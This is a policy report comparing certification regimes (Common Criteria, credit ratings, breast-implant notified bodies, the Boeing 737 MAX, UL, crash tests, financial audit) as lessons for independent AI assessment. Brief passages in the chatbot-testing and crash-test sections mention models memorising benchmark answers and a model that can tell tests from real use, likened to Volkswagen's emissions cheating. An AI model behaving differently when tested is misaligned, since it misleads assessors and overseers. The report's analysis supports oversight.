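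Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002. The requirements came from a ready-made profile intended for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community", which does not describe the internet well. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist, wrote in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003) that customers could be reasonably confident that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. The laboratory could have done everything asked of it and still told customers very little about their main risk. Better access would not have solved this problem, because a laboratory at level 4 already sees detailed design documents and some of the source code.

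Ross Anderson, a security engineer, had already warned in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that vendors would look for the most lenient laboratory. He knew the industry and his prediction is plausible, but he did not measure how often this happened. The government's review of each evaluation should also limit how lenient a laboratory can be. The review does much less to address a narrow security target, because a laboratory can honestly evaluate a product against one.

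The American government created much of the demand for certificates. From 2002 its policy required agencies to buy evaluated products for national security systems, so vendors needed a certificate to sell products for those systems, whether or not buyers learned anything useful from it. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the American scheme lacked performance measures, so officials had difficulty showing that it worked.

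Common Criteria evaluations were also slow and expensive. The UK government cites a 2021 survey in which evaluations took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Each certificate covers a particular version of a product, so a customer may have to choose between the certified version and a newer one with security fixes. This would be a much bigger problem for frontier AI. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so on a Common Criteria timetable, the first model's certificate would have arrived months after its successor.

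Around 2010, the American scheme began to replace vendors' own choice of threats with standard profiles that set out the threats and tests for each type of product. Vendors still choose and pay the laboratory, but they can no longer narrow what is tested to suit themselves. However, someone has to write a profile before a new kind of product can qualify. That is manageable for firewalls, which do roughly the same job every year. AI agents could end up being certified against an outdated list of dangers, or the newest agents could have no certificate at all.

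Some business customers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's opinion on the supplier's security controls. In March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the start-up Delve had fabricated evidence for such reports, drafted the auditors' conclusions and sent customers to firms that signed without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treated these claims as unproven. According to Inc., Delve disputes them and attributes the similarity between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. Inc. also named three clients that had said they were moving to rival platforms, which is evidence that the accusation damaged trust but not that it is true.

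### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. John Moody began selling printed manuals of railroad bond ratings to investors in 1909. In the early 1970s the main agencies started charging bond issuers instead of investors. The economist Lawrence White, in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010), suggests several possible reasons. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a manual without paying, and the collapse of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 had made sound borrowers more eager to prove they were sound. Financial regulators also relied on ratings, so issuers needed one to reach many investors.

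Moody's switched to charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, which allows a rare test of whether the source of payment affects ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's on average. Once S&P charged them too, the difference disappeared, and S&P's ratings rose most for the bonds likely to bring it higher fees. The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before, but a change of method alone would hardly explain the link with fees.

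Thousands of companies issue corporate bonds, so a rating agency can survive losing one as a client. But the mortgage securities of the 2000s came from a small number of investment banks, each of which brought an agency many deals. A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) pays investors from a pool of home loans, and a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) often repackaged pieces of RMBS. Both were complicated enough that investors relied heavily on the rating. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products.

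The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in its 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, that Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS) in 2006 and 2007. They downgraded many within a year. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch over 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). HousingWire reported in *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* that the subcommittee called inaccurate top ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis".

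The agencies did lack some information. They generally accepted the banks' loan data without checking it, and their models relied on data from years when American house prices had mostly risen. But *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* presents evidence that analysts at both companies knew about lax lending and poor-quality loans before the crash. Accurate ratings would have discouraged buyers, slowed the flow of new deals and cut the agencies' profits.

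Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) and found that one leading agency often departed from its own main model to give more of a deal the top rating, AAA. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. These adjustments, together with a loosely applied default standard, left the average AAA portion with only the protection that the agency's model required for BBB, a much lower rating. More data would not stop an agency from overruling its own model in a client's favour.

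*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* argues against blaming the issuer-pays model. It points out that banks issued very few new subprime securities after June 2007, so S&P then had no new business to win by keeping its old ratings high. That is a fair objection to one explanation for slow downgrades in late 2007, but it doesn't explain generous ratings during the boom, when there was plenty of business to win. The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, alleging that it had inflated ratings to protect its market share and profits. S&P settled for $1.5 billion in 2015 without admitting that it had broken the law.

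If investors paid for ratings again, the photocopier problem would return, because a rating is close to a public good. *Ratings Reform* (2014) adds that investors have their own conflict of interest, since they dislike downgrades of bonds they already own. It also argues that more competition would probably make ratings inflation worse, which is consistent with the models of ratings shopping.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 left issuers paying for their own ratings but made rating agencies easier to sue. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Tang and Palia (2014) found no improvement in corporate bond ratings after the law. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting their reputations. An agency may be sued for rating a bad bond too high, but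 it usually only annoys a client by rating a good one too low.

*The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found almost the reverse for American state governments, whose S&P ratings became higher and more stable after the law, with fewer downgrades. The two studies cover different kinds of borrower, and both compare periods before and after a severe recession, so neither can cleanly separate the law's effect from the recovery. Neither examines mortgage securities, where the worst failures happened. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that liability alone made ratings more accurate.

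The Senate voted for a more direct reform, in which a board would assign rating agencies to new structured securities, somewhat like the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat. The final Act only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

Like the mortgage market, frontier AI has a few very large clients and products that outsiders struggle to judge. But AI assessors are harder to grade than credit rating agencies. A bond eventually pays or defaults, so investors can compare agencies by counting how many of their AAA bonds failed. There is no agreed count of failures for comparing AI assessors.

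### Breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants in many countries. EU law required a "notified body" to examine PIP's quality system before the company could put the European CE mark on the implants. Notified bodies are certifiers, usually private, that a national government has approved. Manufacturers could choose which one to use, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany.

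TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. From October 2002, PIP secretly filled many implants with an unapproved silicone gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that month. Euronews (2021) reports that its founder later received a four-year prison sentence. A lawyer for the victims said there were 400,000 of them worldwide, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

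TÜV only had to examine the design of the implants, inspect the factory and return periodically. It was also allowed to arrive without warning, test products and demand any information it could justify needing. In a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV had no general duty to use these optional powers, but had to take all the steps necessary to find out if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules (*Judgment in Case C-219/15*, 2017). The law therefore gave TÜV deep access to the manufacturer, but the manufacturer was also its client and would have preferred that TÜV not use that access.

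TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice every time. It never inspected business records or ordered tests of the implants, according to the facts the German courts supplied for the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). But the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department. They missed that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, though it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together.

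PIP had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the computer system, but its figures for approved gel were accurate, so an auditor could have caught the fraud by comparing two genuine numbers. A surprise visit would also have exposed it, because PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Calling the gel's supplier might have exposed it too.

TÜV maintained that it could not have detected the fraud within the tasks the rules gave it. Its lawyers argued that PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant, and that comparing purchases with production would have meant allowing for stocks and cancelled orders. They also argued that PIP's recorded rupture rate had been close to other manufacturers' until late 2009. Stocks might explain a small shortfall, but it is hard to see how they could explain a year without any purchases. The rupture rates,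 if accurate, illustrate how little customers can learn from experience with a product like this.

The litigation against TÜV went back and forth for more than a decade.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling quashed and case sent to Paris |
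| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV liable in a separate group of claims |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV liable, but only from September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV's fault confirmed in the Aix claims, but compensation sent to Lyon for reconsideration |

In the separate claims, judges accepted 13,456 women as claimants and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each, about €40 million in total, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The Cour de cassation later sent the question of compensation back because the appeal court had contradicted itself. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, although PIP's fraud began in 2002 and the first audit that should have caught it was in November 2004.

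Final awards may be larger. Thirteen women received an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Patients fared much worse in Germany, where every court that had heard such a case had cleared TÜV when National Law Review published *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's Federal Court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017.

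In the laboratory games of Dulleck and colleagues, liability prevented undertreatment because it applied immediately and in every case. The courts that heard claims against TÜV disagreed with one another, and they ruled years after its audits. A certifier in that position may reasonably expect to keep its fees and never pay damages for its mistakes.

The EU rewrote its rules in 2017. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and for the riskiest devices they must, where appropriate, check that purchases of materials match the quantity of finished products. Manufacturers may no longer apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and they must disclose earlier applications that they withdrew or that another body refused. These rules address the missed check and some of the ways manufacturers could shop around, but manufacturers still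 choose and pay their certifier. The French medical journal Prescrire expected the stronger powers to take several years to have an effect.

Comparing gel with implants closely resembles the proposal by Brundage and colleagues to track an AI developer's use of computing power. To escape notice, a developer hiding a training run would, like PIP, have to falsify two sets of records consistently. But testing the product itself is harder in AI. A chemist with one implant could have identified the gel, while an assessor with full access to an AI model may still be unable to predict what it will do.

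### The Boeing 737 MAX

No airliner may carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. Boeing could not choose a more lenient regulator or threaten to stop paying one. But the FAA lacked the staff and detailed knowledge to check a modern aircraft by itself, so it authorised about 1,500 Boeing employees to do much of the work on its behalf, under the supervision of about 40 FAA employees.

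The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in steep climbs. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, using a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

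The FAA knew that MCAS existed but poorly understood how it had changed. In Boeing's early design, the software could move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, by 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that separate groups at the FAA had received fragments of information about MCAS, so nobody there could easily see what it all meant.

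Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) found that four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA had known about this result, and none had told the agency.

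Those employees worked for Boeing, which had strong commercial reasons to present MCAS as a minor feature. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

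Missing information explains the original certification fairly well, but not why the MAX was still flying in March 2019. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA had the most important information by then and did too little with it. The House committee also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, so the agency was susceptible to pressure even though Boeing didn't pay it.

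In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including their assumptions about how pilots will react. Under the law, the FAA approves each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019, and it began returning part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

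Like Boeing, AI developers know more about their products than outside assessors do, and their advantage is often larger. Boeing's change to MCAS after the FAA's early review is a good example of what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. The internal teams that check safety controls under the White House accord could face the same conflict of interest as Boeing's authorised employees.

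In other respects an AI assessor's position is worse. The FAA could demand documents and ground an aircraft, while most AI assessors can do neither. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators recover flight recorders and publish their findings, but an AI system can harm people without anyone tracing the cause. Aviation engineers also work to a numerical target of no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Boeing's analysis of MCAS went wrong partly because of its assumptions about pilots, and investigators could show where it went wrong because the assumptions and the target were written down.

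## Certification markets where independent testing took hold

Buyers can't see most of the faults in electrical goods, cars or company accounts, yet outside checks on all three became strict enough to rely on. In each market, someone with a stake in honest results gained influence over the checks, though the companies being checked often still paid for them.

### Electrical goods and the fire insurers

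At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, at least 100,000 electric bulbs ran on wiring that few people knew how to make safe. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the installations. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, he then set up a laboratory above a fire patrol station with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' associations. The laboratory grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Wernick recounts in *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc.* that its first report, in March 1894, was on an asbestos paper whose manufacturer said it neither burned nor absorbed water. The laboratory found that the paper did absorb water, though it would not burn.

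Fire insurers had good reason to want honest tests, because they paid for fire losses. Their national association put about $300,000 into UL's predecessor company, according to the tax ruling *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (Arnold, 1942). A single insurer would probably not have paid that much. If fifty equal-sized insurers had shared the market, one acting alone would have received only 2% of the benefit, so UL would have had to prevent $15 million of losses for that insurer to recover its money. For the fifty together, $300,000 of prevented losses would have been enough. The association thus dealt with private firms' reluctance to fund a public good.

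Around 1916, fees from manufacturers began to cover UL's costs, and the insurers stopped supporting it directly. From then on, UL operated under the auditee-pays model and made good profits. An appeals court later refused it a tax exemption as a charity, and Judge Minton wrote that its work "may be good business, but it is not charity" (*Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*, 1943).

Three arrangements probably kept the fees from corrupting the tests. Manufacturers paid the testing fee whether or not their product passed, so UL did not lose it by failing a product. Insurance executives held 13 of the 15 seats on UL's board, and their companies would have paid for the fires that lenient tests allowed. Manufacturers also had little to gain by looking for an easier laboratory, because most American fire insurers and many public authorities accepted or required a UL listing. The source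 for how widely listings were accepted or required is a UL sales pamphlet quoted by Arnold, but about 3,000 manufacturers had contracts with UL by the late 1930s, so they evidently valued a listing.

UL's handling of electric irons suggests that it was willing to disappoint clients. The irons became popular after 1912 but often started fires, and UL listed none until 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control passed. However, UL published only its approvals. A shopper who saw an iron without a UL label could not tell whether it had failed the tests or had never been submitted.

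UL also checked that goods in shops matched the sample it had tested. In a 1914 speech that Schulte (2012) reprints in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, Merrill said that testing a sample was not enough and that 60% of UL's work took place outside the laboratory. Its inspectors visited about 1,000 factories and attached labels only to products that matched the approved sample. In some industries they also retested goods that customers had been using for months or years. AI assessors would need similar checks to catch configuration drift.

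Fees from routine work helped UL develop new methods. In 1907 it began testing roofs by aiming 36 burners at a full mock-up and dropping red-hot discs on it. In 1910 it joined a group of insurers and the government's standards bureau in a study of how building columns behave in a fire. The study, published in 1919, produced a standard curve for how fast a test furnace should heat up, which engineers still use. Few AI tests have stayed useful for even ten years. In 1937 UL set up a research division for problems of general interest and distributed its bulletins for free.

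Nobody has measured how many fires UL prevented. Arnold accepted that UL's work had led to lower fire insurance rates, but building codes, sprinklers and fire brigades were also improving. UL's case is better evidence of how a testing body can stay rigorous while its clients fund it than of how much good its tests did.

### Crash tests on cars from the showroom

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers and their associations fund entirely, began rating cars in 1995. The government already ran crash tests and set minimum standards, but the institute wanted carmakers to go further. For its own tests, it buys cars from dealers as an ordinary customer would, according to IIHS's *About our tests*, so a carmaker can't refuse a test or prepare a special car for it. The institute also bases some ratings on manufacturers' test data, which it verifies. This saves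 money but requires more trust.

In the institute's original test, a car hit a barrier at 40 mph with 40% of its front. Engineers measured how far the structure crumpled into the cabin, read sensors in a dummy and studied how the dummy moved. They then rated the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Shoppers can compare frontal ratings only between cars of similar weight, because a heavier car hits the barrier with more energy, but they can compare side ratings across all cars, because the same moving barrier hits each one.

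Most cars eventually earned good ratings on each test, and a test that everyone passes no longer gives carmakers a reason to improve. The institute then tightened or dropped the test.

| Test | Introduced | Early results | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front | 1995 | Most cars marginal or poor | Dummy added in the back seat, 2022 |
| Side | 2003 | About one in five good | 82% more crash energy, 2021 |
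| Roof strength | 2009 | Mixed | Dropped in 2022, after nearly all cars earned good ratings |
| Small overlap front, driver's side | 2012 | Mixed | Separate passenger-side test added, 2017 |

The institute added the passenger-side test because some carmakers had strengthened only the side it was testing. Training a model to pass a benchmark is similar, except that a car with one stronger side is still safer than before, while a model that has memorised the answers to a test may be no better.

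Euro NCAP, which rates cars in Europe, has a wider set of backers: governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies. Each member pays for the assessment of at least one model a year, but manufacturers can also pay for tests of their own cars. Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained* says the procedure is the same in both cases. If a model is on sale, Euro NCAP generally buys the cars anonymously from dealers. If it is not, Euro NCAP picks cars at random from early production, at the factory or from a list.

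The rules that took effect in January 2026, in Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), address several ways a paying manufacturer might try to influence a result:

- No laboratory may test the same make more than three times in a row.
- The laboratory must compare the car's software version with the latest one the manufacturer has declared, and Euro NCAP publishes the version.
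- If inspectors find prototype parts, a standard car has to go through the test again. For its next two models, the manufacturer also loses the right to have cars chosen from a list.
- A base rating counts only safety equipment that comes as standard on the whole range, which excludes features that drivers must pay for by subscription.

A manufacturer can ask for a second test after an unexpected failure, and the new result replaces the old one. The manufacturer has to identify the cause, fix it in production, recall or update the cars already sold, and pay for the work, which discourages retesting just to get a better score. A similar rule would make it harder for an AI developer to publish only its best run.

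### How many lives the ratings saved

The institute's own researchers estimate that its front, side and roof tests saved 48,352 lives in the United States between 1999 and 2024 (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*). For each year and type of crash, they calculated

lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G).

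Here D is the number of actual deaths, E is the fraction by which the death rate is lower in good-rated cars than in other rated cars, G is the share of rated cars on the road with a good rating, and G₀ is that share when the test was new. Suppose that 1,000 people died, good-rated cars cut the death rate by half, and their share had grown from 20% to 80%. The formula gives 500 lives saved, because 1,500 people would have died if the share had stayed at 20%.

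The estimate therefore assumes that without the ratings, the share of good cars would never have grown. That is unlikely, since carmakers were also responding to government tests, new regulations and better technology. Schumacher and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cars with airbags and, from certain model years, only those with side airbags and electronic stability control. They did not adjust for drivers' ages or cars' weights. A 2024 government report on lives saved by car safety features attributed almost none to either testing programme, because the improvements overlapped too much to separate.

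The researchers value the lives saved at $538 billion, nearly 900 times the $600 million that insurers had contributed. This ratio counts only the insurers' money, not what carmakers spent on redesigning their cars. Even if the ratings account for only a tenth of the lives saved, the benefit would be about 90 times what insurers contributed.

The link between ratings and deaths is better established than the total. An analysis of ten years of crashes found that a driver hit on the left side was 70% less likely to die in a good-rated car than in a poor-rated one. *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, used police reports of more than 200,000 two-car crashes in Sweden. It found that the risk of fatal injury was 40% lower (plus or minus 16 percentage points) in five-star cars than in two-star cars. An older study,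 *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, also found that cars with more stars protected people better, but that the link might be weaker for individual models.

A rating may also mislead people about situations the test covers poorly. In a small American sample of fatal crashes, *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no link between side ratings and deaths among adults in the back seat. Only 172 passengers were in rated cars, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

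### Financial audit after Enron

Auditors have to work inside the company they audit, usually at its expense, because a company's accounts can't be bought and taken apart the way a car can. The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron used a web of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In 2001 it admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and it went bankrupt that December.

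The Andersen case weakens the argument that large auditors are honest because they have more to lose. Enron's fees were about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of some $9 billion. By the earlier formula, even a 1% chance of exposure would have made leniency not worth the risk for the firm. But the partners who handled Enron had far more riding on that client than the firm did. Andersen employees shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. It soon stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but little of the firm remained by then.

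The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required them to change the lead partner every five years. It also replaced a system in which accounting firms reviewed one another with inspections by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Companies still pay their own auditors, but a compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for the board.

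The board inspects the largest firms every year and firms with 100 or fewer listed clients at least once every three years. For PCAOB's *2025 Inspection of Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors selected 64 audits and reviewed part of each. Their method resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that they mostly study the auditor's files instead of measuring the company again. They can detect a skipped step more easily than a fraud the auditor missed.

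The most serious finding inspectors can make is that an auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The table shows how often they made this finding in the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

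| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient audits | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

These rates are a poor measure of audit quality. A deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong, and inspectors choose many audits because they look risky. The rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the chance that luck explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000, which leaves changes in the audits, the inspection methods or the board's attitude as possible causes. The government had replaced the board's leaders and cut its budget the year before (Ellis, 2026). In June 2026 the board also proposed dropping a rule that would have required the largest firms to hire outside experts to evaluate their quality controls (Law360's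 *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Better audits may still explain part of the fall, but the inspection results alone can't show whether they do.

Investors' behaviour is more informative. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, compares companies that came under the new oversight at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after oversight began, which suggests that investors found the earnings figures more believable. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found that companies sold new shares at larger discounts if inspectors had found fault with their auditor, at least among auditors inspected every three years. If the poor inspection caused the larger discount, those companies had a financial incentive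 to choose a better auditor, which buyers who want only a certificate lack.

The improvement has been uneven. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

The German payments company Wirecard shows how badly audits can still fail. EY approved its accounts for about a decade, although journalists at the Financial Times had been raising doubts since 2015. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. In June 2020, EY refused to approve the latest accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion in Asian bank accounts existed, and Wirecard collapsed within days. The Financial Times later reported that EY had gone more than three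 years without asking one of the banks directly about the money.

Wirecard was outside the American system, but Germany had its own public body for inspecting auditors. Wirecard's auditor, EY, also had a large business to protect and the right to ask for bank records. Like TÜV Rheinland in the breast implant case, EY could have exposed the fraud with a simple check that it already had the access to make.

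### Five conditions, applied to AI

The three markets suggest five conditions that make rigorous testing easier to sustain. The table compares them with a deployed AI application, such as a hiring tool, and with a frontier model.

| Condition | Electrical goods | Car crash tests | Financial audit | Deployed AI application | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester can get the product without permission | Once on sale | Yes | No | Often | Public version only |
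| Losses can be traced and priced | Mostly | Yes | Usually, but late | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Someone other than the seller pays | Only at first | Mostly | No, but companies must fund inspections | Sometimes | Partly |
| Results are comparable | Pass or no label | Yes, with limits | Poorly | For narrow tasks | With difficulty |
| Tests are renewed | Yes | Yes | Slowly | Usually feasible | Yes, but too slowly |

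Only crash tests come close to meeting all five conditions. UL and financial auditors were paid mainly by the companies they examined, so outside payment helps but is not essential. UL's insurers and the accounting board's inspectors seem to have partly made up for its absence by overseeing the testers. Traceable losses are not enough by themselves, since credit ratings failed even though investors could always count how many bonds defaulted. The comparison shows which advantages AI assessors lack, but a few well-known cases can't show how much each condition matters.

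Assessors can get hold of ordinary applications most easily. For example, they can subscribe to a hiring tool and send it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Face-matching software sold only to police forces is harder to get, though a force could let an assessor test its copy if its contract allows.

Losses are difficult to trace to an AI system. For cars, researchers can link deaths to a particular model because a US federal database of fatal crashes records enough of each car's identification number. A bank can add up the money it loses when a fraud detector fails, but an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake. Harm from a frontier model is even harder to trace because the model may run inside thousands of other companies' products. Insurers also can't use past claims to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

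Testing of frontier models gets somewhat more independent funding than testing of many ordinary applications. Donors fund METR and taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, whereas the company that builds or uses an ordinary AI product usually pays for its assessment. But the funding for frontier testing supports a small number of specialists, and the White House accord leaves developers to hire their own auditors.

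Laboratories can realistically produce comparable scores when several products do the same job. For example, a laboratory can give every face-matching program the same photographs and publish the error rates side by side. General-purpose models are harder to compare because their scores depend more on the software around them. Changing that software changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by much more than the gap between many competing models.

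Renewing tests is the hardest condition to meet for frontier models. The institute's original front crash test lasted 27 years before its first major update, partly because carmakers need years to redesign a car. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, went from almost impossible to almost solved in about six months. Insurers also provide the institute with a steady income, so it doesn't have to find new customers whenever it replaces a test. Steady funding would help AI testers too, although they would have to spend it much faster.

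### How a chatbot differs from a car on a forecourt

Testing a public chatbot has some of the advantages of testing a car bought from a dealer. An assessor can open an account under an ordinary name, test the version that customers use instead of a sample chosen by the developer, and publish the results. This should reveal many of the faults that affect users directly.

But the owner of a car can cut it open, while a chatbot's customer gets only black-box access. Downloading a model whose developer has published the weights is much closer to buying a car. The developer of a hosted chatbot can also change it halfway through a test, or recognise the assessor's account and treat it differently. Volkswagen did something similar with software that switched on its diesel cars' full pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test. Researchers at West Virginia University found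 the excess pollution in 2014 by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, which they could do without Volkswagen's help. An assessor could do the same with several unidentified accounts and realistic conversations, if the developer's terms allow it. This would not help with a model that can itself tell tests from real use.

Testers who use only the public interface cannot examine models that the company has not released. Carmakers' prototypes rarely endanger the public, so crash testers lose little by ignoring them. Brundage and colleagues point out that a frontier AI model can cause harm even if it never goes into a public product. Nearly all the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased research model, so someone could have tested ChatGPT very well that July and learned nothing about that model.

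Assessors also can't tell from the interface whether the company protects its weights from thieves, whether managers overruled a safety team, or whether anyone softened an unfavourable test result. To find out, they need to read records and interview staff, much as financial auditors do. They would also need the independence to use that access properly, and EY's failure at Wirecard suggests that independence is harder to secure than access.

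## Proposed remedies and which failure each one addresses

A government that thinks companies buy too little assessment can require them to buy more. But it also has to decide who may do the work, who pays and what the assessor may see. Otherwise, companies may comply without learning much about their systems.

### Making assessment compulsory

New York City requires audits of hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

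impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, and no group has a selection rate above 30%, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7, or even 0.3, and keep using the tool. Publication can still help rejected applicants, who bear the harm, because they and their lawyers can use the ratio in a discrimination claim.

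Very few employers published anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that strongly influence a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do.

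When the state comptroller's staff later examined the city's enforcement of the law, they reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Fines can reach $1,500 a day after the first violation, or more than half a million dollars a year for a persistent offender, so the weak point is detection, since rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't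 know exists.

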